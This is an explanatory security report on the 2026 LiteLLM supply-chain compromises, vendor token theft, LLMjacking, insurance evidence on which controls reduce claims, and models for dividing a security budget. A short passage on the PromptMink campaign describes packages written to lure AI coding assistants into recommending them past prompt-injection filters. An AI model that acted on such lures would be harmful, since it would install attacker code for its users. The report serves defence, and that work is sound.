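The first attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that checks software for known flaws. Trend Micro says thousands of projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. Its developer, Aqua Security, disclosed an intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua as saying that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials as they appeared. On 19 March the attacker, apparently a criminal group called TeamPCP, compromised Trivy itself.

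LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a routine check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three weaknesses that made this check a route for attack. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could fetch a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment also held long-lasting credentials for publishing to PyPI and other registries. The compromised scanner could therefore read those credentials, even though it did not need them for scanning.

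On 24 March the attacker used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and, according to FutureSearch (2026), version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. The second version contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even in a program that never used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

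LiteLLM was a good target for this kind of theft because it sits between applications and AI providers and often has access to the keys for several providers. Agent frameworks and other AI tools install LiteLLM as a dependency, so a company could receive the malicious version without knowing it used the library.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware disrupted his computer. The malware might have stayed online longer if the attackers had tested it better.

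Sources disagree on how long the compromised LiteLLM package stayed up. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is the best to use because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. It also reports that the first user complaint arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which rules out LiteLLM's figure.

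### How many victims?

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 in 152 minutes, so roughly 46% of the expected installs fetched a malicious version. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version available. The rest had specified an older version and were unaffected. LiteLLM's official server image, a ready-made package of the software, was also unaffected because its developers had fixed the version of every dependency.

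Download counts are a poor measure of the harm a compromised package causes. One company's pipeline may install the same package hundreds of times a day on temporary machines, some of which hold no secrets, while a single download to an engineer's laptop can expose every key stored there.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security company, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500, though the two figures may agree because both firms studied the same stolen data. A company's domain is counted whether the thieves obtained a working administrator's key or an expired password for a test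 account.

Security companies also publish yearly counts of malicious packages, which are even harder to interpret. Suppose attackers upload 1,000 malicious packages in each of two years, and scanners find 40% of them in the first year and 60% in the second. The published count rises from 400 to 600, although attackers uploaded the same number. Detection on PyPI has probably improved. PyPI added a button for reporting malware in 2024, and reports from a group of trusted researchers can now trigger an automatic quarantine.

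Totals also depend on whether they count packages or attacks. In May 2026, one campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, which would be a single event in a count of attacks but more than 170 in a count of packages. These totals help show what methods attackers use, but a rise from one year to the next is weak evidence that a company's own risk has risen by the same proportion.

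### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It planned separate environments for tests, scans and publishing, and replaced its long-lived PyPI credentials with short-lived ones. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the project also signed its server images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. On 21 October, an attacker still used this process to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

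The company's first updates suggested that its tokens had leaked through its own logs. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, replaced that account two days later. They traced the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the steps:

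1. On 27 May somebody saved a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental service for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the service. Its agents proposed code changes using a GitHub token, and this token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker copied it and gained control of every repository.
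3. The attacker then added automated jobs that collected secrets, and obtained similar tokens for two more engineers.
4. Earlier in the week of the release, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. IT-Administrator says it did so to deliver daily bug fixes to customers.
5. On 21 October the attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

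Help Net Security reports that the attacker used the third account to delete records of the work, which left investigators with fewer logs. Two-person approval failed because one attacker controlled both accounts. The laptop rule might still have stopped the release, since stealing a token does not give an attacker the laptop. It is not known whether the attacker had been waiting for such a change or was lucky.

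The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at 23 million a week, which would normally mean about 237,000 in that time, so roughly a fifth of installs fetched the malicious version. The share in March was nearly half. More users may have pinned LiteLLM to a specific version after the first attack, but the improvement is uncertain because the two download counts come from different sources and times of day.

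| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| First weakness | Compromised scanner in the build pipeline | Master key in a public repository |
| Stolen access | Publishing credentials | GitHub tokens of three engineers |
| Method of publishing | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 44 min |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official server image | Unaffected | Also malicious |

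Companies that used the official image were safe in March, but using it was not enough in October (last row). For more than two and a half hours, the tags "latest" and "main-stable", which always point to a recent image, pointed to the malicious one. Companies that named an exact earlier version were safe both times.

### What a valid attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which pipeline built a piece of software and from what source. On PyPI, attestations work with Trusted Publishers, a system in which a project registers its pipeline with PyPI in advance. To publish, the pipeline proves its identity and receives a short-lived upload token, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal. Users can also notice if a release lacks the usual attestation, as it would if someone had uploaded it directly.

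This would have helped in March, when the attacker bypassed the pipeline, but it does much less against an attacker who controls the pipeline. In May 2026 attackers took over the pipeline of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, and used it to produce malicious versions with valid attestations. The attestations correctly recorded that the usual pipeline had built the software, but they could not show that the person directing it was unauthorized.

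The TanStack malware was a worm, a program that spreads itself, and it also reached the packages of the AI developer Mistral AI. A package worm can spread by stealing a developer's publishing credentials and using them to infect that developer's packages. According to LiteLLM, the campaign included packages on npm and two on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, which Python programs use to reach Mistral's models. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without installing that package. When a few lines of a company's own code can do the same job as a package, the simplest protection is to do without the package.

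LiteLLM's October release had a similar problem with signatures. The company acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. But the build records named the server image's source repository as `Berri-AI/litellm`, while the real one is `BerriAI/litellm`, without the hyphen. A customer whose software accepted only images from the exact repository name could have rejected this one automatically, though a person reading the record would probably have missed the hyphen.

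Attestations are therefore most useful when a company checks their contents against a rule it set beforehand. Even a strict rule fails if the attacker can put malicious code into the genuine repository. In November LiteLLM moved to a signing method without a stored key, so there is none to steal. But an attacker who controlled the pipeline could presumably still use it to sign a release.

### Sandboxes and coding assistants

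The previous sections recommended running a risky agent on an isolated machine, often called a sandbox. Several companies rent out sandboxes, and a developer installs the provider's kit, a package that starts the sandbox and sends it work. In the Tensorlake case of October 2026, the kit of one such provider was compromised. Sandboxing doesn't protect against this, because a sandbox restricts only the code inside it. The kit has to run outside, on the developer's laptop or the company's server, where it can read any credentials stored there.

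If the invoicing company used such a kit, it could install the kit on a separate machine that holds only the token for the sandbox service. An attacker who compromised the kit could then run up a bill and read the agent's work, but could not copy the engineer's other keys. The company would still need to treat this machine as exposed, even though it bought the sandbox for safety.

Attackers have also begun to write packages to appeal to AI coding assistants, as in the PromptMink campaign. When an engineer asks an assistant to add a feature, the assistant may suggest a package based on its name, description and documentation, all of which the package's author controls. An attacker can describe a package as the exact solution to a common request and include clear examples for the assistant to copy. The description doesn't need a hidden instruction, so a prompt injection filter may not flag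 it.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, and the attacker has to persuade somebody to install them. In the LiteLLM attacks, by contrast, the attacker hijacked a package that thousands of companies already trusted. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many for anyone to examine each closely. A developer might be put off by a new package that nobody else seems to use, but an AI assistant might not check whether anyone uses it. An engineer who reviews the assistant's proposed change may concentrate on the new code and skip the line that adds the dependency.

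The invoicing company's assistant can open code changes, so the company should decide on new dependencies separately. Its pipeline could block any package not on an approved list, and an engineer could add a package after checking its age, publisher and source. This would slow down some routine work, but it would also catch packages that an assistant had chosen for bad reasons, even when no attacker was involved.

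### Vendors that hold the keys

The other kind of supplier attack exploits access that customers have given a vendor, and it doesn't require them to install anything malicious. Many AI services need access to a company's email, files or customer records. When an employee clicks "allow", the company's account system gives the service a token that works without her password and often without another login check. An attacker who steals the service's tokens can read the data of every customer who granted one.

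The Salesloft Drift theft of 2025, described earlier, exposed customers' Salesforce records in this way. The customers' strong perimeters and hardware keys made little difference, because the thieves used tokens that Salesforce was already configured to accept.

The risk grows with the number of vendors. If a company gives tokens to 20 services, and each has a hypothetical 2% chance a year of having them stolen, the company has about a 33% chance of at least one theft in a year, assuming the thefts are independent. The damage depends on what each token allows. At the invoicing company, a service that drafts replies might need to read only one support mailbox, but an employee in a hurry could give it access to every mailbox and permission to send mail.

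LiteLLM's experimental agent service had the same fault inside a single company. Its agents needed to propose code changes, but somebody gave them an owner's token that could change anything. If the token had been limited to proposing changes in one repository, the leaked master key would still have been a serious problem, but it would not by itself have led to control of the release pipeline.

A company that runs its own AI gateway, a server that stores the keys for all its model providers, doesn't have to give those keys to an outside vendor, but it must protect the gateway. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed several flaws in its gateway software, including SQL injection in the code that checks API keys. Another flaw could copy keys into logs that administrators could read. An unpatched AI gateway exposed to the internet may give an attacker access to as many AI accounts as a compromised package would.

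### AI tools that nobody approved

Staff often adopt AI tools without asking the security team. An employee might connect a free meeting assistant to her work calendar, or an engineer might install a coding tool with his personal account. Even an honest, well-run vendor can suffer a breach, and when it announces one, the company doesn't know that it has an access token to revoke.

The October LiteLLM malware searched for the login files of the coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. After such a theft, a security team replaces every key it knows was on the affected machine, but it would miss the login for an unapproved tool, which the thief could keep using. An engineer who fears punishment for installing the tool may not mention it.

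Forbidding all AI tools would probably lead more employees to hide their use of them. A company can instead set its email and file services to require an administrator's approval before any outside application gets an access token, and promise an answer within a day or two. It can also offer a tool that does what employees want. These measures give the company a list of the services that can read its data continuously, but they won't reveal text that an employee copies into a public chatbot.

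### What thieves do with AI access

Stolen access to AI models is valuable in itself. Researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing which stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach AI models about four and a half hours after the October malware sent out its data. They linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense.

A thief can use the access or sell it. Buyers get a powerful model at a discount, and the provider sees the victim's name on the account. Using that name may matter more than the discount to buyers whom the provider has banned or who live where it does not offer the model. Investigators who trace a crime committed with the model may also arrive first at the innocent company named on the account.

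This makes small companies more attractive targets. The invoicing company's customer database might be hard to sell, but an AI account with a high spending limit is useful to any attacker. In the earlier section's model, stolen AI access adds to *V*, the value of a successful attack, even if the data is worth nothing.

A spending limit caps the loss, and an alert on unusual use can reveal the theft, but either can also be triggered when nothing has been stolen. In July 2026, for example, a fault in LiteLLM's software doubled or tripled some teams' daily spending for the same work. A company whose bill triples therefore has to find out which key caused the increase, which is much easier if each application has its own key.

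### Which defence would have stopped which attack?

The LiteLLM cases and the theft of a vendor's tokens require different defences. The first two defences in the table are for companies that install packages, and the other three also apply to the organisations that publish them.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Vendor's tokens stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Protected users who had them | Protected users who had them | No effect |
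| Three-day wait for new releases | Would have protected users | Would have protected users | No effect |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Would probably have prevented the upload | A narrow token would have blocked the attacker's path | Limits what thieves can take, and for how long |
| Isolated builds | Would probably have prevented the theft of credentials | Little effect on an attacker with an owner's token | No effect |
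| Rapid key replacement | Might have stopped the attack at Trivy | Would have stopped the known path | Limits the damage |

Fixing a version means naming the exact release to install. A lock file does this for every dependency, including those that other packages bring in, and stores a checksum for each. PyPI warns that a plain list of version numbers is not enough, because it lacks the checksums. In build pipelines, developers should also identify each tool by a hash of its contents, since whoever controls a repository can move a label such as "v2" to different code. However, if an engineer updates the lock file during the two hours when a malicious release is available, every later install from that file will include the malware.

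Isolating the scanner from the publishing step addresses the weakness that made the March attack possible. The scanner gets a copy of the code and returns its findings, and only the publishing step can obtain permission to publish. A compromised scanner can then steal little except the code, which is already public in an open-source project. Isolation did not protect LiteLLM in October, because the attacker could rewrite the instructions for every step.

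Incomplete key replacement contributed to both attacks. Aqua cancelled its credentials over several days, which may have allowed the attacker to copy the new ones. LiteLLM's team identified the exposed master key in May but left it working until October. Before issuing new keys, a team must cancel any token the attacker could use to read them, even if this stops the build pipeline for an afternoon. After replacing a key, somebody should try the old one to confirm that it fails.

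### What waiting costs

With a waiting period, the installer ignores releases newer than, for example, three days. PyPI recommends this, and common installation tools now support it. In March the same attackers put malware into a package from Telnyx, a communications company, and the malicious version stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Even a one-day wait would have avoided this attack and the two LiteLLM attacks, since the longest exposure among the three was under four hours.

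Waiting also delays fixes for security flaws. A rough calculation can show when it is worthwhile. Suppose *a* malicious releases a year appear among a company's dependencies, and *q* is the chance that its pipeline fetches one before the registry removes it. Suppose also that the company needs *r* urgent fixes a year, that it waits *d* days for each, and that attackers have a chance *h* per day of exploiting an unfixed flaw. If both kinds of intrusion do equal damage, waiting helps when

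$$aq > rdh$$

The invoicing company builds its product once a night. A malicious release available for 152 minutes at a random time has about an 11% chance of coinciding with a build. If one such release appears every two years, *aq* is about 0.053. With 10 urgent fixes a year, a three-day wait exposes the company to known flaws for 30 extra days a year, so waiting is worthwhile only if *h* is below about 0.18% per day. For a company that builds every hour, *q* is close to 1 and the threshold rises to about 1.7%. A one-day wait triples both thresholds, so it may be better for packages that face the internet.

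The company can avoid most of this trade-off by exempting security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that propose updates, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. An engineer can also override the wait for a particular release. The exemption has to depend on a published security notice or a person's judgement rather than the publisher's own description of the release, because an attacker who had taken over the publisher could call a malicious release "urgent".

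AI may make it riskier to delay installing security fixes. LiteLLM argues that publishing a fix can now reveal the flaw to attackers immediately, because AI agents can work it out from the change. It has introduced a private registry that will give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before it publishes them. Customers with access can update before attackers see the change, but users of the public version will have to wait, and an attacker who has found the flaw independently could exploit it in the meantime.

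Another objection is that waiting works only if other people install new releases first. McMahon found the March malware because he ran it, and users sent PyPI 13 reports that day. If everybody waited three days, fewer early victims would report malware. Security companies weaken this objection because they examine new releases without installing them on working machines, so they can report malware before it has a victim. But malware that stays inactive for a week and hides well from scanners could still go undetected for the three days. A component of the October malware checked a file on GitHub every hour for further instructions, and the file was empty when researchers looked at it.

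## Which protections do measured results and official guidance put first?

The best evidence on which protections to adopt first comes from insurers and brokers, because they can learn what security their customers had and which of them later made a claim. It favours exposing less to attackers and patching quickly, which are mostly perimeter measures. However, none of the main studies compares protections across all four routes or measures a protection for the AI component.

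### Eighteen studies of real organisations

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that linked organisations' security measures to insurance claims, ransomware attacks, infected machines or the cost of breaches. Because these outcomes were so different, the review looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top and did not average the effects.

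Attack surface management came first. It reduces the ways attackers can get in, for example by applying secure settings, turning off risky services and closing ports, the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections. Patching speed came second. Customers of the insurer Coalition with one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Running software that its maker no longer supported was associated with a claim rate about 3.7 times as high.

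Claim rates also differed by product. Coalition's customers with internet-facing devices from Fortinet, a maker of remote-access equipment, were three times as likely to claim. The insurer At-Bay found in 2023 that 0.19% of firms running their own Microsoft Exchange email servers made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. But different kinds of companies choose these products, so the products themselves may not explain the differences in claims.

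A company cannot change everything that affects its risk. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Most of the studies scanned organisations from the internet. A scan can detect an old mail server, but not how the help desk handles resets, what staff accounts are allowed to do or which suppliers hold tokens. The strong results for perimeter security therefore partly reflect what researchers can measure. The review calls this the searchlight effect and warns against drawing strong conclusions from the lack of findings about other controls.

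### Marsh McLennan's questionnaires

The closest thing to a comparison across routes is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023. Marsh McLennan, whose businesses include a large insurance broker, matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents that customers reported but that caused no insured loss. For each control it calculated a "signal strength":

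$$S = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{control absent})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{control present})}$$

A value of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to report an incident. The table gives nine of the results.

| Control | Signal strength | Organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings automatically | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
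| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security monitoring centre | 2.19 | 88% |
| Seven-day target for patching high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Seven-day target for patching critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% |
| Opening email attachments in isolation first | 1.56 | 75% |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote, administrator and sensitive access | 1.44 | Not given |

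These controls cover software flaws, stolen logins and deceptive emails, but not suppliers. Marsh McLennan includes supplier management among its 12 key controls but studied only the nine it expected to have a large effect on how often incidents happen. It left out incident response planning for the same reason, and two years later that control ranked fifth in its data.

### Why a useless control can look effective

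Companies that adopt one control tend to be better run in other ways. Suppose half of all companies are well run and 2% of them make a claim each year, compared with 8% of the rest. Now suppose a control does nothing at all, but 80% of the well-run companies have it and only 20% of the others do. The claim rate among companies with the control is

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 8\% = 3.2\%$$

and among companies without it, the rate is 6.8%. The useless control gets a signal strength of 2.1, about the same as Marsh McLennan's figure for a security monitoring centre.

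*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login check does not help anyone restore encrypted files, so the likeliest explanation is that companies with multi-factor authentication were also better prepared to recover.

The patching figures in the table are similarly odd, because a quick target for high-severity flaws has a larger signal strength than one for critical flaws, which are supposed to be more dangerous. Only 24% of organisations had the high-severity target, so answering "yes" may mainly be a sign of an unusually good security team. The severity scores are also an imperfect guide to which flaws attackers use.

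The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Banks buy the best controls but still suffer many attacks because more criminals target them, so a comparison that ignores this will make good controls look weak.

A different problem with hardening is that almost all organisations say they do it. In a sample of 1,000 organisations, 96% adoption would leave only 40 without it. If 2% of the other 960 made a claim and five of the 40 did, the signal strength would be 6.25, but two fewer claims among the 40 would reduce it to 3.75. If all 1,000 had the control, nobody could calculate a signal strength, even for a control that prevented thousands of intrusions.

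### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication worked very well in studies of individual accounts. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, a Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%. A Google study found that checks tied to a device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Both companies were evaluating their own products.

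Marsh McLennan found a much smaller effect across whole organisations. Requiring multi-factor authentication for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, and requiring it for administrators had 0.85. Taken literally, 0.85 means that protecting administrators' accounts makes a claim more likely, which is hard to believe. Organisations that required it in all three settings did better, at 1.44.

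The review suggests that companies may introduce the control inconsistently, or that Marsh McLennan's clients may face more capable attackers. Account recovery could also explain some of the gap, because break-ins through a help desk that resets accounts for convincing callers would appear in insurance claims but not in a study of ordinary logins.

### From having a control to using it well

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) updates the ranking but keeps hardening first, followed by software that detects intrusions on individual computers, then monitoring, staff training and incident response planning. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) describes planning as top of the list, but Marsh McLennan's announcement puts it fifth.

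Adoption of multi-factor authentication had reached 90% to 100%, so the update compared stronger and weaker versions. Organisations using a phishing-resistant version were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than those using a weaker one. Each additional 25% of computers covered by detection software was associated with a further 10% reduction in risk. If these reductions compound, extending coverage from a quarter of computers to all of them would mean about 27% less risk. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

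These effects are much smaller than the 82% reduction implied by the 2023 figure for hardening. Rehearsals might prevent serious incidents directly, because a team that reacts quickly can stop an intrusion before it does much harm. Rehearsals might also just be something that well-run companies do.

Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the quality of training mattered more than its frequency, and that automated patching was linked to better results. The questionnaire's patching answers need caution because they record what organisations aim for. The share with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% between the two reports, but Verizon's scans of a different set of organisations showed actual patching getting worse in 2025.

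### Does Cyber Essentials prevent claims?

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations with basic technical controls, including up-to-date software and limits on who can use accounts and data. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from DSIT, the government's technology department, cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. The NCSC later cited a figure of 92% from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification.

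A UK government press release says that certified organisations made "92% fewer insurance claims" and that this proves the scheme works. That wording leaves out how many organisations were certified. If one policyholder in 13 were certified, certified organisations would make about 92% fewer claims in total than the others even if certification had no effect. The NCSC's version avoids this problem by comparing how likely each group was to claim.

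Both versions compare organisations that chose certification with organisations that did not. DSIT acknowledges that the scheme's users may already have been more inclined towards good security. In its survey, users rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never had a certificate. About three quarters of users had taken precautions beyond those in the scheme. However, 35% said they had first obtained a certificate mainly because government contracts required it. Claims data on that group alone would be more informative, because fewer of its members chose certification freely.

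DSIT also cites a 2015 evaluation, not based on real losses, in which the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a later study by the same lead researcher, in which researchers picked 200 known flaws at random and worked out on paper how they would affect four imaginary companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the relevant flaws. But the researchers assumed that companies installed patches on time, and real attackers choose flaws that suit them rather than picking at random.

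The evidence that requiring certification from suppliers reduces incidents is weaker. In a speech about the scheme's first ten years, the UK government said organisations with this requirement have fewer third-party incidents. Among the users DSIT surveyed, 8% had noticed such a reduction and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

Even if the 92% figure is accurate, it mainly covers the common, low-skill attacks that the scheme was designed to stop. It provides little evidence of how well the scheme protects against a persistent attacker who would phone the help desk after being blocked at the network perimeter.

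### Newer claims and a possible case of displacement

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policy years (one policy year is one customer insured for one year). Email was again the most common way in overall, but Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that remote-access services were the entry point in 87% of ransomware claims in 2025 and email in none. Ransomware claims cost an average of $508,000, compared with $221,000 for all claims. A company could therefore protect email first to reduce the number of incidents, or remote access first to reduce its risk of the most expensive ones.

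Help Net Security says that better email filtering pushed attackers towards remote-access equipment. If so, attackers avoided a strong defence by targeting the perimeter, which is the opposite of what the usual version of the claim predicts. The main evidence is the growing share of ransomware intrusions that began through virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect from outside. Among intrusions with a known entry point, that share rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

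The VPN share of intrusions can rise without attackers switching to VPNs. If 100 intrusions included 38 through VPNs, and better filtering cut the other 62 to 14, the VPN share would rise to 73% with no additional VPN attacks. At-Bay reports that the frequency of ransomware claims was stable between 2024 and 2025, so the rise in the VPN share from 66% to 73% suggests about a tenth more VPN intrusions that year. This is consistent with attackers switching from other methods, but they may instead have found new flaws in popular devices. One in three ransomware claims involved equipment from a single maker, SonicWall.

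### What official guidance adds

Guidance usually lists protections without ranking them. In *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit that publishes widely used security standards, matches its controls to the main problems in Verizon's report. The table compares these recommendations with the outcome data.

| Problem | Recommended controls | Outcome evidence |
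|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | List all software, find and fix flaws continuously | Patching speed ranked second in the 18-study review |
| Stolen credentials | Secure settings, account management, limits on access | Strong for secure settings, mixed for multi-factor authentication |
| Human element | Training | Signal strength of 1.76 for yearly phishing tests |
| Ransomware | Data recovery | Victims with backups were no less likely to pay |
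| Third parties | Account management, limits on access, supplier management | Mostly users' impressions |

In the same study, 65% of victims who were able to recover paid, compared with 84% of those who were not, so the result for backups is less discouraging than it looks. A company should therefore store copies of its data and practise restoring them.

Guidance and measured results both support patching and secure settings. Together they are stronger evidence than either alone, because the Center for Internet Security reasons from how attacks work, while insurers look at who suffered losses. Verizon's data cover only what attackers do, so they don't measure whether a recommended control would have stopped them.

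David C also gives no loss data to support the advice to restrict what an AI assistant can access. A company should probably still follow such advice when the weakness is well understood and the protection is cheap.

### What 272 experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The experts estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. Their estimate was 12% if organisations and governments took "pragmatic" precautions.

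Those figures concern people who use AI as a weapon. Attacks on AI systems themselves come under a separate risk, security vulnerabilities, which was not among the five that the experts considered most severe. The results also cannot be used to rank protections, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague and different experts may have imagined different ones. The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of what the experts believed rather than real-world frequencies.

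The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose models the most responsibility for acting. Even if the invoicing company agrees, it still has to decide what its own assistant may read and do.

### AI measures without outcome data

Researchers have tested many protections for the AI component, but the studies of claims and incidents do not show whether companies that use them suffer fewer losses. Some of these protections have counterparts in ordinary security that do have outcome data.

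| AI-specific measure | Evidence so far | Nearest measured counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what an assistant can read and do | Analysis of how attacks work | Managed administrator rights (2.92) |
| Filters for injected instructions | Simulated attacks | Isolated opening of email attachments (1.56) |
| Training a model to resist injection | Simulated attacks and competitions | None |
| Scanning a model for backdoors | Models that researchers poisoned | None |
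| Showing reviewers independent evidence | Experiments, many of them in medicine | None |

The comparison adds some support for limiting an assistant's permissions, but it works less well for filters. An email system can open an attachment on an isolated machine and watch what it does, while an injection filter has to judge the meaning of text.

Outcome data may take years to collect. If one policyholder in 20,000 suffered a recognised loss from prompt injection each year, 100,000 policy years would contain about five cases, too few to compare one filter with another. Even with ordinary attacks, insurers have trouble telling safer customers from riskier ones. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) attributes this partly to insurers' limited view of what happens inside their customers' systems. Insurers would also have to ask what permissions an AI assistant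 has in those systems, and the person completing the questionnaire would need to know.

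## How should a fixed budget be divided among the routes?

The invoicing company has to set next year's security budget long before insurers can tell it what each protection is worth. Economists and computer scientists have built models for this kind of decision. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how the attacker behaves, and those assumptions can change how the company should divide its budget.

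### Spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that protects one set of information, such as a customer list. Let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one, and let *v* be the chance that an attempt succeeds against the existing protections. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending a further *z* reduces the chance of success to *S(z, v)*, so the expected net benefit is

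$$[v - S(z, v)]L - z$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by a little less than the dollar before it. A company should therefore keep spending until the next dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

They work out the best amount for two classes of breach function. The simpler one is

$$S(z, v) = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}}$$

where *α* and *β* describe how well the spending works. Suppose *L* is $400,000, *v* is 0.5, *α* is 0.00001 and *β* is 1. The expected loss is $200,000, and the best additional investment is about $41,000, which lowers the chance of success from 50% to 35%. If the company spent $100,000, the chance would fall to 25%, but the extra $59,000 would save only about $41,000.

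In the other class, $S(z, v) = v^{\alpha z + 1}$, protection becomes extremely expensive when the information is very exposed. With the same *α* and *L*, the company should spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7, so the weakest point is not always the best place to spend. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a planned sale of part of a business. So many people may know about the sale that keeping it secret would cost too much.

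For both classes, the best investment never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is often much lower (about 21% in the example above). *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended this result to many other breach functions, while Willemson and Hausken found cases in which it fails. Gordon and Loeb assume that security spending has no fixed costs, and they exclude catastrophic losses.

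*Investing in Cybersecurity* applies the rule to an imaginary manufacturer with many databases. One is worth $100 million and has a 20% chance of a breach. The first million dollars spent on protecting it reduces the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million and the third by $1.7 million. The fourth saves only the $1 million it costs, so the manufacturer stops there. It then does the same for each other database. This works if attackers do not respond to the spending, but a thief who finds one database well protected may try another.

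### When the attacker moves second

Security games are models in which a defender commits to a plan, and an attacker observes it and then chooses the best target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems based on them. Los Angeles airport used one to place police checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals used the other to assign officers to flights. Neither organisation could protect everything at once, so both systems randomised their schedules. Somebody who watched the airport for a month might learn how often police guarded each terminal, but not which one they would guard the next day.

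The invoicing company could randomise in the same way if it has one analyst who can check either password resets or new software packages each day. Most of its spending is not random, but the company still moves first and the attacker responds. It can list every way of dividing the budget, work out how the attacker would respond to each, and choose the division with the smallest expected loss.

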